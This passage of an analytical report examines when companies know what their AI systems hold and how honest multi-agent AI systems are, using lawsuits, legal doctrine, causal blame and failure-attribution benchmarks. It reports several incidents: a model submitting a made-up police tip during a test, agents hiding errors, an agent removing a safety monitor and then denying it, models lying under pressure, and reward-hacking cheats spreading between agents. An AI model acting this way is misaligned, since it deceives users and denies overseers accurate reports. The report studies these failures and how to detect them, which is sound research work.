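Even a very accurate monitor can raise more false alarms than a company can review quickly. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts. If a monitor wrongly flagged 0.01 percent of them, it would raise about 48,000 false alarms, and an employee spending one minute on each would need about 800 hours to read them. It would be unreasonable to treat a company as knowing what a transcript contains as soon as its monitor flags it. But the number of flags is not a fair excuse if the company chose to employ too few reviewers or never sorted the flags by seriousness.

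Some flags have an immediate effect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks that action from running, ends the task and alerts a person. This prevents harm even before any employee understands what happened. The company also can't easily deny that it had notice, because its own software sent the alert.

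Treating flags as knowledge might discourage companies from using monitors. Constructive knowledge reduces this problem if courts apply it consistently, because a company without monitors is then answerable for what a reasonable monitor would have found. Courts would also need to look at why a company changed an alert threshold. Raising it because reviewers were missing serious cases among thousands of trivial ones is defensible, but doing so to avoid alerts the company would have to report to a regulator would be evidence of wilful blindness.

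### Flags in two sets of lawsuits against OpenAI

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, Matthew and Maria Raine are suing OpenAI over the death by suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, in April 2025. Their complaint, filed in San Francisco that August, alleges that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged 377 of Adam's messages to ChatGPT for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50 percent confidence and 23 with more than 90 percent. It also alleges that the number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week to more than 20 a week, that ChatGPT's memory store recorded his age, and that the system never ended a conversation. In its answer, OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

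If the allegations are accurate, different parts of the system had the risk scores, the user's age and the conversation. A single message flagged with 50 percent confidence would be weak evidence of danger, but a rising number of flags from one 16-year-old's account would be much stronger. A monitor that scores each message separately will not detect that rise unless another component counts the flags. The family also alleges that the monitor gave an image he sent on the last day a score of 0 percent. A low score like that should not cancel months of earlier warnings. These facts would support a claim that OpenAI should have known about the danger. To prove recklessness, the family would need evidence that people at the company knew of the risk and disregarded it.

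These questions are still before the courts. On 1 December 2026, Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* reported 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, where the Raines had also sued. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, the families are only now learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

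The lawsuits over the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, concern a flag that people had read. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed two members of her family at home, then five students and an educational assistant at her former school. OpenAI had flagged her conversations about gun violence in June 2025 but did not tell the police, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). The province sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in September. Citing whistleblowers who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*, it alleges that members of the safety team recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. After the attack, OpenAI said that it had banned the account in 2025 but that the conversations had not met its threshold for contacting the police.

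By early September, survivors and victims' families had brought 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. Because employees had read the conversations, a court would not have to combine scattered information to find that OpenAI knew what they contained. It would be harder to show that OpenAI knew the user would attack a school eight months later, since many people who write about gun violence never commit any. If the province proves that leaders rejected a specific recommendation to call the police, its case would be closer to recklessness than to wilful blindness, because they would have known of the risk and decided not to act on it.

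A company's threshold for referring conversations to the police can help a court judge its decision about whether to refer one. Brinsa (2026) complains in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that Anthropic referred two conversations to the police within six weeks without publishing a threshold. A written threshold would let a court see whether the company had followed its own rule, and whether the rule was reasonable given the number of users and the seriousness of the possible harm.

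### The false tip in Philadelphia

In an automated test that Anthropic was running on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. As Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes, the model filled in the site's form and said it might have information about a case. It claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained none. The model's instructions were not to log in, make purchases or "submit anything destructive", but they did not rule out submitting forms.

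The police website marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Until 28 September, both organisations had a record of the tip but neither knew about it. Of the two records, only Anthropic's transcript showed that a machine had invented the sighting, so Anthropic could have discovered this from its own files alone.

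Anthropic had actual knowledge from 28 September, when its staff found the tip. Nothing in the reporting suggests that anyone there suspected it earlier and avoided looking, so wilful blindness does not apply. Constructive knowledge is harder to decide. Anthropic had started reviewing old transcripts in July, beginning with cybersecurity tests and leaving those it considered less risky until last. That order was sensible given the number of transcripts, but a model sent to random websites is likely to encounter forms, and a simple program could have listed every form it submitted. A court might reasonably conclude that Anthropic should have known within days.

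By the German standard, Anthropic stored the information but was slow to look it up. Anthropic then took nine days to tell the police, though the German duty mainly concerns sharing information within an organisation. Anthropic says it told the police as soon as it finished its technical review. The police called the delay of more than two months unacceptable. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That is true of the outcome, but in Philadelphia a spam filter stopped the tip before any of Anthropic's monitors flagged it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can reliably catch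 such behaviour.

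## When a statement by the system is honest

A company that ought to have known about a defect may still have told its customer nothing that anyone there believed to be false. Philosophers generally agree that a liar asserts something they believe to be false, and many add that a liar must intend to deceive. Statements can also go wrong in other ways. The orchestrator that answered the question about order 402 could have produced any of these, depending on what it had in its context:

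| Kind of statement | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| False | It reads a test record that wrongly shows a pass, and says that batch 17 passed | The statement does not match the facts |
| Careless | It reads "one exception logged", does not ask what the exception was, and says there are no known defects | The speaker had a reason to check and did not |
| Misleading | It knows that the order contains a failed batch, and says "testing is complete and the order is ready" | The words are true, but the customer will conclude that the goods passed |
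| Lie | It knows that the order contains a failed batch, and says there are no known defects | The speaker asserts what it believes to be false |

A statement is honest if it matches what the speaker believes, even if that belief is inaccurate and doesn't match the facts. A lie or a careless statement can happen to be true. If the orchestrator believes that batch 17 failed but tells the customer that it passed, it is lying, even if the record was wrong and the batch was sound.

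Some philosophers define lying without requiring an intent to deceive. Suppose a camera records a student cheating, and the student denies it to a dean who has watched the recording. The student cannot expect to deceive the dean, but the denial still seems to be a lie. This definition is easier to apply to language models because an investigator doesn't have to decide whether a model has intentions.

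The original answer about order 402 was careless. It was also false if a defect counts as known whenever the system's records together reveal it. Whether it was dishonest depends on whose beliefs count as the system's beliefs.

### Testing the honesty of one model

Many tests that claim to measure a model's honesty really measure its accuracy, according to Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*. Their own test separates the two:

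1. A prompt gives the model a reason to say something false, and asks it a question.
2. Neutral prompts ask about the same fact, to find out what the model believes.
3. If the statement under pressure contradicts the neutral answer, the model has lied.
4. Comparing the neutral answer with the truth gives the model's accuracy.

Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Leading models often lied under pressure, although most score well on truthfulness tests.

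*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes the six kinds of examples in MASK, which has more than 1,500 in total. Some ask the model to invent statistics or continue a draft that contains falsehoods, and others test whether it maintains a false claim it has already made. In one kind, the model's instructions privately give it the relevant facts and encourage it to tell the user something else. Examples of this kind don't need a neutral question because the facts are already in the model's context.

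A neutral answer is only indirect evidence of belief. If a supplier trained a model to call the supplier's products safe in every conversation, the model would give the same answer with and without pressure, and the test would count a false answer as an honest mistake. Gekhman and colleagues also found cases where a model's internal activations encoded the correct answer but the model never produced it.

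The method extends fairly easily to a discussion among agents. When Mansuri and colleagues compared what agents said publicly with what they answered in private, they were still comparing each agent with itself. In a composite system, however, one component may make the statement while another has the fact. An evaluator testing the system that handled order 402 could put the neutral question in three places:

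- **To the orchestrator, with its original context.** It might say that it cannot tell whether the exception affects the order. This is less confident than "no known defects", so the test would detect an overstatement, but it would not find the failed batch.
- **To subagent 1.** It would say that batch 17 failed. But subagent 1 told the customer nothing, and its report of "one exception logged" was true.
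- **To the whole system, from the start.** The orchestrator would start new subagents, and this time one of them might name the batch. The test would then record a lie, although the system had simply found more information on the second attempt.

An evaluator can test whether the original answer was a lie or the result of missing information by putting both facts in the orchestrator's context and repeating the customer's question many times. If the orchestrator then reports the defect in nearly every run, missing information probably explains the original answer. If it often still reassures the customer, it is willing to lie. Subagent 1 needs a separate test in which its task gives it a reason to report that a failed batch passed.

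### Group assertions and group lies

Philosophers who study lying by groups also have to separate the speaker from the believer. Lackey, who ties a group's beliefs to what its members actually think, distinguishes two ways a group can assert something. Members can coordinate to convey a message together, as when ten protesters each hold up one letter of a slogan. Lackey contrasts this with co-authors who each write a different part of an article. A group can also assert something through a spokesperson with the authority to speak for it on that subject. A company that lets an orchestrator answer its customers has given the orchestrator something like this role, so "no known defects" is plausibly the company's assertion even if no employee ever saw it.

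On Lackey's definition, a group lies to someone if and only if it tells them something it believes is false and intends to deceive them about it. The definition does not include what the spokesperson believes. Suppose a company's managers know that most batches fail, but write instructions telling the orchestrator that every product has passed its tests. If the orchestrator has no evidence against this and repeats it to customers, the company has lied to them even though the orchestrator has not.

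The original answer about order 402 was not a group lie, because no component believed that the order was defective. If subagent 1 alone had hidden the failed test, Lackey's definition would probably still not count the answer as a group lie, since a group believes something only if a significant percentage of its operative members believe it. That result seems right for one dishonest clerk in a large firm, but less right for a system in which subagent 1 was the only source of information about testing.

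Lackey also uses group lies to argue against accounts on which a group believes whatever its members jointly accept. On these accounts, a tobacco company whose board officially accepts that smoking is harmless could not be lying when it says so. Schwengerer (2022), in *Defending Joint Acceptance Accounts of Group Belief*, replies that the argument is not decisive. Lackey's worry is practical for composite systems, because joint acceptance would let a developer make a company's reassurances count as honest with one line of instructions.

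Critics also argue that Lackey's account counts too much as assertion, because a spokesperson can convey something without stating it. "Testing is complete and the order is ready" conveys that the goods are safe but doesn't say so. On a stricter view, a group asserts only what it explicitly presents as true, so that reply would be misleading but not a lie. A customer who relied on it might not care about the difference, but it matters to a developer who writes a rule against lying and wants to know what the rule doesn't cover.

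### Whose state of mind counts in court

In fraud cases, courts have to decide whether one person's statement and another person's knowledge can together make a lie. In the English case *Armstrong v Strain*, the owner of a bungalow knew that it had suffered from subsidence. His agent, who did not know this, recommended it to the buyers, and the owner did not know what the agent would say. Devlin said that two innocent states of mind cannot add up to a dishonest one, and the Court of Appeal agreed with him that this was not fraud. It would have been fraud if the owner had kept the agent ignorant so that the agent would reassure buyers, because the owner himself would then have been dishonest.

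The High Court of Australia took a stricter view of companies in *Krakowski v Eurolynx Properties* in 1995. The Krakowskis bought a shop as an investment, partly because of the rent its tenant had agreed to pay. They did not know that the seller had made a separate agreement giving the tenant a rent-free period and a large payment. The court found fraud, and held that a company cannot escape responsibility by dividing one transaction among several officers who each know part of it. Because the seller had made the hidden agreement itself, as part of the same deal, the case is weaker support for combining facts that different departments learned separately and innocently.

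In the United States, the dispute is mostly about statements to investors. Investors who sue for securities fraud must show scienter, which means an intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness about the truth. "Collective scienter" can mean adding up what all of a company's employees knew, an approach most courts reject. It can also mean inferring that someone responsible for a statement must have known it was false, without naming that person.

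In *Makor v. Tellabs* (2008), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted that a court can infer a company's scienter without knowing which officials had it. Judge Posner imagined General Motors announcing that it had sold a million sport utility vehicles in a year when it had sold none. Officials who knew the truth would surely have approved such an announcement. Posner also explained why courts should not simply add up what different employees know. A junior employee's mistake may become the premise of an executive's statement, and the executive may at worst have been careless in not noticing it. The company would then have said something false, but no one would have committed fraud.

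In *In re Omnicare*, decided in 2014, the Sixth Circuit listed the people whose states of mind can count. The case concerned a pharmacy company that had told investors it was obeying the law, although internal audits had found problems. The court upheld the dismissal of the suit because the investors had not shown enough evidence of scienter. Its list adapts quite naturally to order 402:

| Whose state of mind counts | Equivalent for order 402 |
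|---|---|
| Whoever made the statement | The orchestrator |
| Whoever requested, prepared, supplied information for, reviewed or approved it beforehand | Both subagents, and the employees who wrote the instructions |
| A senior manager or director who approved, tolerated or recklessly ignored it afterwards | A manager who read the exchange and let the answer stand |

A court today would consider only the people in this table, because the law does not treat a model as a company's agent. The table omits the note about the supplier's suspension because nobody used it to prepare the answer. The monitor is a borderline case because it examined the exchange, but its risk score of 0.7 is not a view about whether the answer was true.

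### Four standards

These tests and cases suggest four standards for judging a composite system's statement. One can require that:

- the answering model did not believe the statement was false;
- nobody who supplied information for the statement or approved it believed that their contribution was false or misleading;
- a reasonable check would not have shown that the statement was false;
- nothing held anywhere in the system, alone or in combination, showed that it was false.

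Three variants of order 402 help distinguish these standards. In the first, subagent 1 reads that batch 17 failed and reports "all tests passed". In the second, the orchestrator tells subagent 1 to report only whether testing is finished and to leave out any failures. In the third, subagent 1 reports the failure in full, but software summarises the orchestrator's conversation and omits the failure before subagent 2 reports what the order contains.

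| Standard | Original case | Subagent hides the failure | Orchestrator asks not to be told | Summary drops the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering model's belief | Met | Met | Met on the literal words | Met |
| Beliefs of suppliers and approvers | Met, unless subagent 1 was vague on purpose | Not met | Not met if the orchestrator suspected a failure | Met |
| Reasonable check | Not met | Depends on whether the check covers the original records | Not met | Probably not met |
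| Everything held anywhere | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |

If honesty depends only on what the answering model believes, a company can make its statements honest by choosing an ignorant model to answer. In all four cases, the orchestrator doesn't believe that the order is defective. But even by this standard, its answer is misleading when it has asked not to be told about defects. "No known defects" implies that somebody looked for defects and would have mentioned any they found, and the orchestrator knows that it prevented this.

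The standard that covers suppliers and approvers follows *Omnicare* and also applies to the subagent that hides a failure. Each contributor has to be judged by whether it believed its own contribution. Subagent 1 had no belief about the final answer because it did not know what order 402 contained, but it knew that "all tests passed" was false. The standard does not resolve the original case, however, because a company can divide the work so finely that every contributor is sincere and customers still receive false reassurance.

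A reasonable-check standard deals with that case, but it arguably measures care rather than honesty. Someone who forgets to look in a file has not lied, and calling them a liar makes it harder to describe people who deceive on purpose. The standard also depends on how thorough the check must be. If subagent 1 is willing to hide a failure, it may also answer a second question falsely, and only checking the original test records would reliably reveal the failure. The check is easier when a summary omits the failure, because the full report is still in the trace and a developer can foresee that summaries lose details.

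If an organisation is assumed to know everything in its records, any organisation with a large archive cannot be honest. Suppose a company has 10 million test records and 1 in 10,000 wrongly reports a failure. A true reassurance would then count as dishonest because of about 1,000 records that nobody had read. The company could protect itself by deleting old records, but this would make its products less safe. Under this standard, a deliberate deception and an accidental omission are also equally dishonest.

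The suppliers-and-approvers standard comes closest to what people ordinarily mean by an honest organisation, because it counts an answer as dishonest if anyone who contributed to it was deceptive, but not if they were sincerely mistaken. The other standards are still useful for other questions. The answering model's belief shows whether one component can be trusted, and a reasonable check shows whether the company took enough care. The combined records show whether "no known defects" was true. An incident report on the original case could state that the answer was false and careless, but that nobody involved had lied.

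### An answering system that knows what its parts know

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in 2019 a property that would bring these standards closer together. He wanted people to be able to question a system about a powerful AI and rely on the system to know at least as much as that AI, including whether it was planning something harmful. He called this property universality. Roughly, an answering system A is universal with respect to a computation C if, once someone has heard A's answer about X, learning what C believes about X would not change their estimate:

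E[X | A's answer, C's belief] ≈ E[X | A's answer]

Suppose the orchestrator assigns a 1 percent probability to order 402 containing a failed batch. Someone who started with that estimate and learned what the two subagents know between them would raise it to 100 percent, so the orchestrator is not universal with respect to its subagents. If it were, it would know about the defect, and its reassurance to the customer would be a lie even by the standard that considers only the answering model's belief.

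The definition requires some way to decide what a part of a system believes. A sufficiently contrived way of decoding a long string of numbers can produce almost any answer. Christiano therefore considers only reasonable ways of ascribing beliefs, but "reasonable" has no precise definition. This is a small problem for a subagent that writes its findings in English, but a large one for the activations inside a model.

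Training a system to be honest is also difficult. In 2021 Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and answers questions about whether it is still there. People watch the vault through cameras and reward the answers they judge correct. This could train the AI to report what it knows, or equally to report what a person watching the cameras would believe. Both kinds of AI earn the same reward until a thief tampers with a camera in a way people cannot detect.

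For an ordinary product, a bigger obstacle may be the amount the orchestrator would have to read, which developers use subagents to reduce. An orchestrator that knew everything would also know other customers' secrets. A supplier could aim only for the orchestrator to always learn whatever its subagents know about defects in the current order. Even then the orchestrator could lie, since universality does not guarantee that a system truthfully reports what it knows.

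### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version on 29 October 2026, built around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The orchestrator in the original case had read two short reports and no records. By this standard, an honest answer might be "Testing is complete, but the records include one exception that I have not looked into."

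KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) explains the rules about memory in the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec. A model should separate what a user said from what it inferred, and should not claim that something has been saved, deleted or forgotten unless it knows this. If a user asks how it used their earlier conversations, it should answer fully and accurately. A similar distinction would be useful for delegated work, between what a subagent reported and what the model checked itself. "A subagent reported that testing is complete" gives a customer much more information about the evidence than "I checked the tests".

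However, a model may not be able to fully describe its context. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) explains that ChatGPT may cut off parts of a very long conversation, and that the user may not know which parts the model can still see. If software has also removed the record of what it cut, the model can sincerely deny having received a fact that was cut. This is much like the variant in which a summary omits the failed test.

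Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, points out a new note that a model should not get around restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly. An orchestrator that may not falsify a test result therefore may not have a subagent falsify it either. According to *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, a related rule protects human oversight by forbidding a model from hiding or falsifying relevant information or evading monitoring, directly or indirectly. A model that notices signs of dangerous or concealed behaviour should report them through legitimate channels where these exist. No instruction in a conversation can override this rule.

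The duty to control and communicate side effects used to have the top level of authority, but 日本時事新聞 notes that users can now override it. A user could presumably tell an agent not to report side effects, even though some may affect other people. Mowshowitz regrets this change and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Order 402 would be a more useful example, because answering honestly in that case requires recognizing that two vague reports don't justify a confident answer.

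OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, used another model to grade how closely several models followed an earlier version in 596 short conversations. GPT-4o complied in 72 percent of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89 percent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 percent. The conversations were simple, everyday and text-only, and OpenAI tests agents separately and internally, so these scores are weak evidence of whether an orchestrator reports its subagents' work honestly.

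### How agents misreport their work

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that models sometimes give false accounts of their own work. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it described a test that removed the images from questions about charts. Its older model o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for GPT-5. A model that describes a chart it never received implies that it has seen the chart. This resembles an orchestrator reassuring a customer about records it has not read.

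In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents of unexpected or worrying behaviour by its models. *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (Irish Times, 2026) reported that systems hid errors, and *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reported that these were the first disclosures under a new reporting framework. The following month, OpenAI described an agent that had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). These incidents show that such behaviour happens, but not how often.

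The denial about the monitor looks like a lie, because the same agent removed the monitor and made the statement. To confirm this, an investigator would have to check whether a record of the removal was still in the agent's context when it answered. If a summary had left it out, the denial would have been false but sincere. If a subagent had removed the monitor and another component had answered the question, the investigator would also need to know what the subagent had reported.

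False reports from subagents are harder to classify. The subagent in *Lost in Delegation* misled its orchestrator by not mentioning a blocked website, but nothing in the trace shows that it meant to. Mansuri and colleagues found clearer evidence of insincerity: agents sometimes hid their disagreement with the majority. An orchestrator that counted these agents' public answers as independent opinions would report more agreement than there was.

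Software can catch some of these false reports without judging anyone's beliefs. If subagent 1 claims to have opened the test records, a program can search the trace for the tool call that opened them. A claim that the records contain nothing important is much harder to check, because another component or a person has to read them and decide what is important to the customer.

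## Finding which component caused a failure

A false or incomplete report matters most to an investigation if it changed the outcome. The usual test is whether the outcome would have been different if the report had been accurate and complete, but this test doesn't work well for order 402. The orchestrator needed to know that batch 17 had failed, which subagent 1 left out of its report, and that the order contained batch 17, which subagent 2 left out. Correcting only one report would not have prevented the false reassurance. By this test neither report caused it, although together they plainly did.

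### Halpern and Pearl's definition of a cause

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl solved this problem by also testing events under altered circumstances. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, set out their definition. A causal model lists variables, such as whether each report was complete, and describes how each depends on the others. An event is then a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

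1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. The outcome depends on the event, either as things were or after some change to other variables. Such a change must not prevent the outcome by itself.
3. The event contains no unnecessary parts.

If subagent 2 had listed batch 17 in its report, whether the customer received a false reassurance would have depended on subagent 1's report. Subagent 1's incomplete report was therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning, so was subagent 2's.

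The definition also deals with backup causes. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it just before Billy's would have. Suzy's throw is a cause because, if Billy had not thrown, the bottle would have broken only if she threw. Billy's throw is not a cause, because his rock never hit the bottle.

Suppose subagent 1 in a composite AI system leaves out a failed test, but a later summary would have dropped it anyway. The omission is a cause of the failure, but the summary is not, because the failed test never reached it. An engineer who repairs only subagent 1 will see the same failure again, so investigators should also look for backup causes.

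### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern measure how much each cause mattered. An event's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that event. An event that is not a cause has degree 0.

If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter has degree 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, each of the six votes already matters and has degree 1. In the case of order 402, the degrees depend on which reports were incomplete:

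| Incomplete reports | Subagent 1's degree | Subagent 2's degree |
|---|---|---|
| Both, as in the original case | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Only subagent 1's | 1 | 0 |
| Only subagent 2's | 0 | 1 |

Degrees of responsibility are not shares of a total, since each of the six winning voters has degree 1. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) stresses that they do not behave like probabilities.

The table leaves out the orchestrator, which could have investigated the exception before answering. If an investigation would have found both facts, the orchestrator's failure to investigate has degree 1, because changing it alone would have prevented the false reassurance. The two reports still have degree 1/2. But if the causal model represents asking about the exception and asking about the order's contents as two independent decisions, each omitted question also has degree 1/2. An incident report that uses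 these numbers therefore needs to list the variables used to calculate them.

Degrees of responsibility can also measure how well a system tolerates faults. If two separate checks catch a defective order, and either would have been enough, each has degree 1/2 for catching it. A single check would have degree 1, and there would be no backup if it failed. The exact calculation may be impractical for long runs. Even when every variable has only two values, deciding whether one event caused another is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for all large cases.

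### Blame depends on what a component knew

The degree of responsibility does not depend on what a component knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define blame as the expected degree of responsibility, given what the agent knew before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one rifle has a live bullet, and none of the marksmen knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has responsibility 1 and the others have 0. If each thinks the bullet is equally likely to be in any of the rifles, all ten have blame 1/10.

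The same calculation separates the two subagents, which had equal degrees of responsibility. Suppose subagent 1 knew that batch 17 had failed, thought there was a 5 percent chance that the order contained it, and was 90 percent sure that subagent 2 would send a complete report. If no one was going to ask follow-up questions, its blame was

0.05 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1/2) = 0.0475.

Suppose subagent 2 knew what the order contained, thought there was a 1 percent chance that the batch had failed, and trusted subagent 1 to the same extent. Its blame would be 0.01 × 0.95, or 0.0095. If the orchestrator thought there was a 10 percent chance that the exception was a failed test on this order, its blame for not investigating would be 0.1, the highest of the three.

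These results depend on how the orchestrator described the task. If it had told subagent 1 that the order had a 60 percent chance of containing batch 17, subagent 1's blame would have been 0.57. A subagent is less to blame for omitting something important when its task description is vague.

Chockler and Halpern also allow blame to be calculated from what an agent should have known. A doctor who has never heard of a drug's side effect has no blame based on the doctor's actual beliefs, but may have a lot if any competent doctor would have checked. Neither measure considers intentions, so a subagent that hides a failure on purpose can get the same score as one that leaves it out to save space. The probabilities are also hard to obtain for a language model. An investigator could give the model its original context many times and ask for an estimate, but the answers may vary with the wording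 of the question.

### The MAST classification

In practice, engineers usually start with a trace and try to classify the failure. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) from a close analysis of 150 traces. Its 14 kinds of failure fall into three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and verification of the result. Their dataset, *MAD*, contains 1,642 traces from seven software frameworks, labeled using MAST.

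*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) attributes 44.2 percent of failures to design problems, 32.3 percent to misalignment between agents and 23.5 percent to verification. Repeating a step is the most common individual failure, at 15.7 percent. Failing to ask for clarification accounts for 6.8 percent and withholding information for 0.8 percent. Order 402 could reasonably receive both of the last two labels, as well as "incomplete verification". Withholding may be more common than 0.8 percent, because a missing fact is harder to notice in a trace than a repeated step.

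Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models would not be enough and that designers need "organizational understanding", in a passage quoted by *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026). *Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, argues that any group with a goal, whether its members are people or programs, has to solve certain universal problems of organising, and that the failures in the MAST data fit these problems "almost perfectly". This is a helpful way to look at order 402, where both subagents searched correctly but nobody had arranged for the results to be compared. However, broad categories can fit almost any failure, so the close fit is only modest evidence for the theory. The paper leaves open which solutions from human organisations would work for AI agents.

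MAST does not cover every kind of failure. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) examined 50 randomly chosen failures from its own collection and judged that MAST had no way to classify 39 of them, although MAST makes finer distinctions about coordination between agents. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), which studies agents that keep their information private from one another, lists some failures that have no equivalent in MAST, such as when an agent has a useful capability that the others never discover.

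### Naming the agent and the step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models could identify which component caused a failure. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts marked the responsible agent and the step at which it made the decisive error. An error was decisive if correcting it, and carrying out the later steps correctly, would have turned the failure into a success. When a run had several decisive errors, the experts chose the earliest.

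The experts spent 84 hours labeling the failures, about 27 minutes each, and were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels before discussing them. With the best method for each task, GPT-4o named the right agent in 53.5 percent of cases and the right step in 14.2 percent. On short logs, the model found the step less often than random guessing would have when it was given the whole log at once. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, accuracy at finding the step fell almost to zero. The methods were better at finding patterns across many failures. They all correctly identified the agent that most often caused failures in one system, which helps an engineer decide what to improve but doesn't show which agent caused a particular failure.

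Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested several on part of the same dataset:

| Model | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
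| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |

Judging from the percentages, there were only 28 long logs, and Opus 4.8 found the step that caused the failure in just one more of them than Opus 5 did. Even the best of these models picked the wrong step in most long logs.

Small models trained for this task can also do well. *ASCon* (2026) reports 81.6 percent accuracy in identifying the responsible agent and 63.9 percent in identifying the step, but on a different benchmark, so its scores are not directly comparable. *StepFinder* (2026), another dedicated model, found the step more often than prompted language models did, especially in long logs.

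Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, built the TraceElephant benchmark from 220 failures with complete traces. Given the correct answer to the original task, their best method for analysing a stored trace identified the responsible agent in 65.9 percent of cases and the responsible step in 30.3 percent. Without that answer, accuracy fell to 59.1 and 26.1 percent. In Magentic-One, one of the three systems they studied, the method found 52 percent of the decisive errors made late in a run but only 8 percent of those made early, probably because the effects of a bad plan take time to appear.

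Part of the difficulty is that the right answer depends on the rule. TraceElephant looks for the point at which failure became unavoidable. If a later component was responsible for catching an earlier mistake, the decisive error is its failure to do so. The different rules give different results for order 402:

| Rule | Result for order 402 |
|---|---|
| Who&When: earliest decisive error | Whichever subagent reported first, or the orchestrator if its instructions were already a mistake |
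| TraceElephant: when failure became unavoidable | The orchestrator, when it answered without investigating |
| Degree of responsibility | Each report 1/2, and the failure to investigate 1 |

If the subagents worked in parallel, Who&When's rule could blame one of them just because it finished first. TraceElephant's rule is more useful for deciding where a check failed, but it could draw attention away from careless reports that an overloaded orchestrator had to correct every time. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for one failure because the causes often interact. That approach suits this case better.

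People and models disagree about what caused a failure, even with shared instructions. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators chose exactly the same point of failure in 73.9 percent of cases. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that AI judges sometimes disagreed about the cause even with identical information. An accuracy score therefore partly measures how well a method matches one group's judgement.

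### Cheating that spreads between agents

Failures sometimes result partly from how the agents interact. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study this. Agents received programming problems with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. They were told not to write code aimed at particular tests and to report any task they could not complete. In the team experiments, they could also open a file of their teammates' work, where code that passed the visible tests was usually labelled as accepted.

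Of agents working alone, 7 percent cheated to pass the faulty test. In teams, 94 percent of those who had seen a teammate's accepted cheat cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who had seen only honest work. A more controlled experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the file. Adding one raised the share of GPT-4.1 agents that cheated from 9 to 86 percent. If 9 percent would have cheated anyway, that entry caused at least 77 of every 86 cheats, or about 90 percent.

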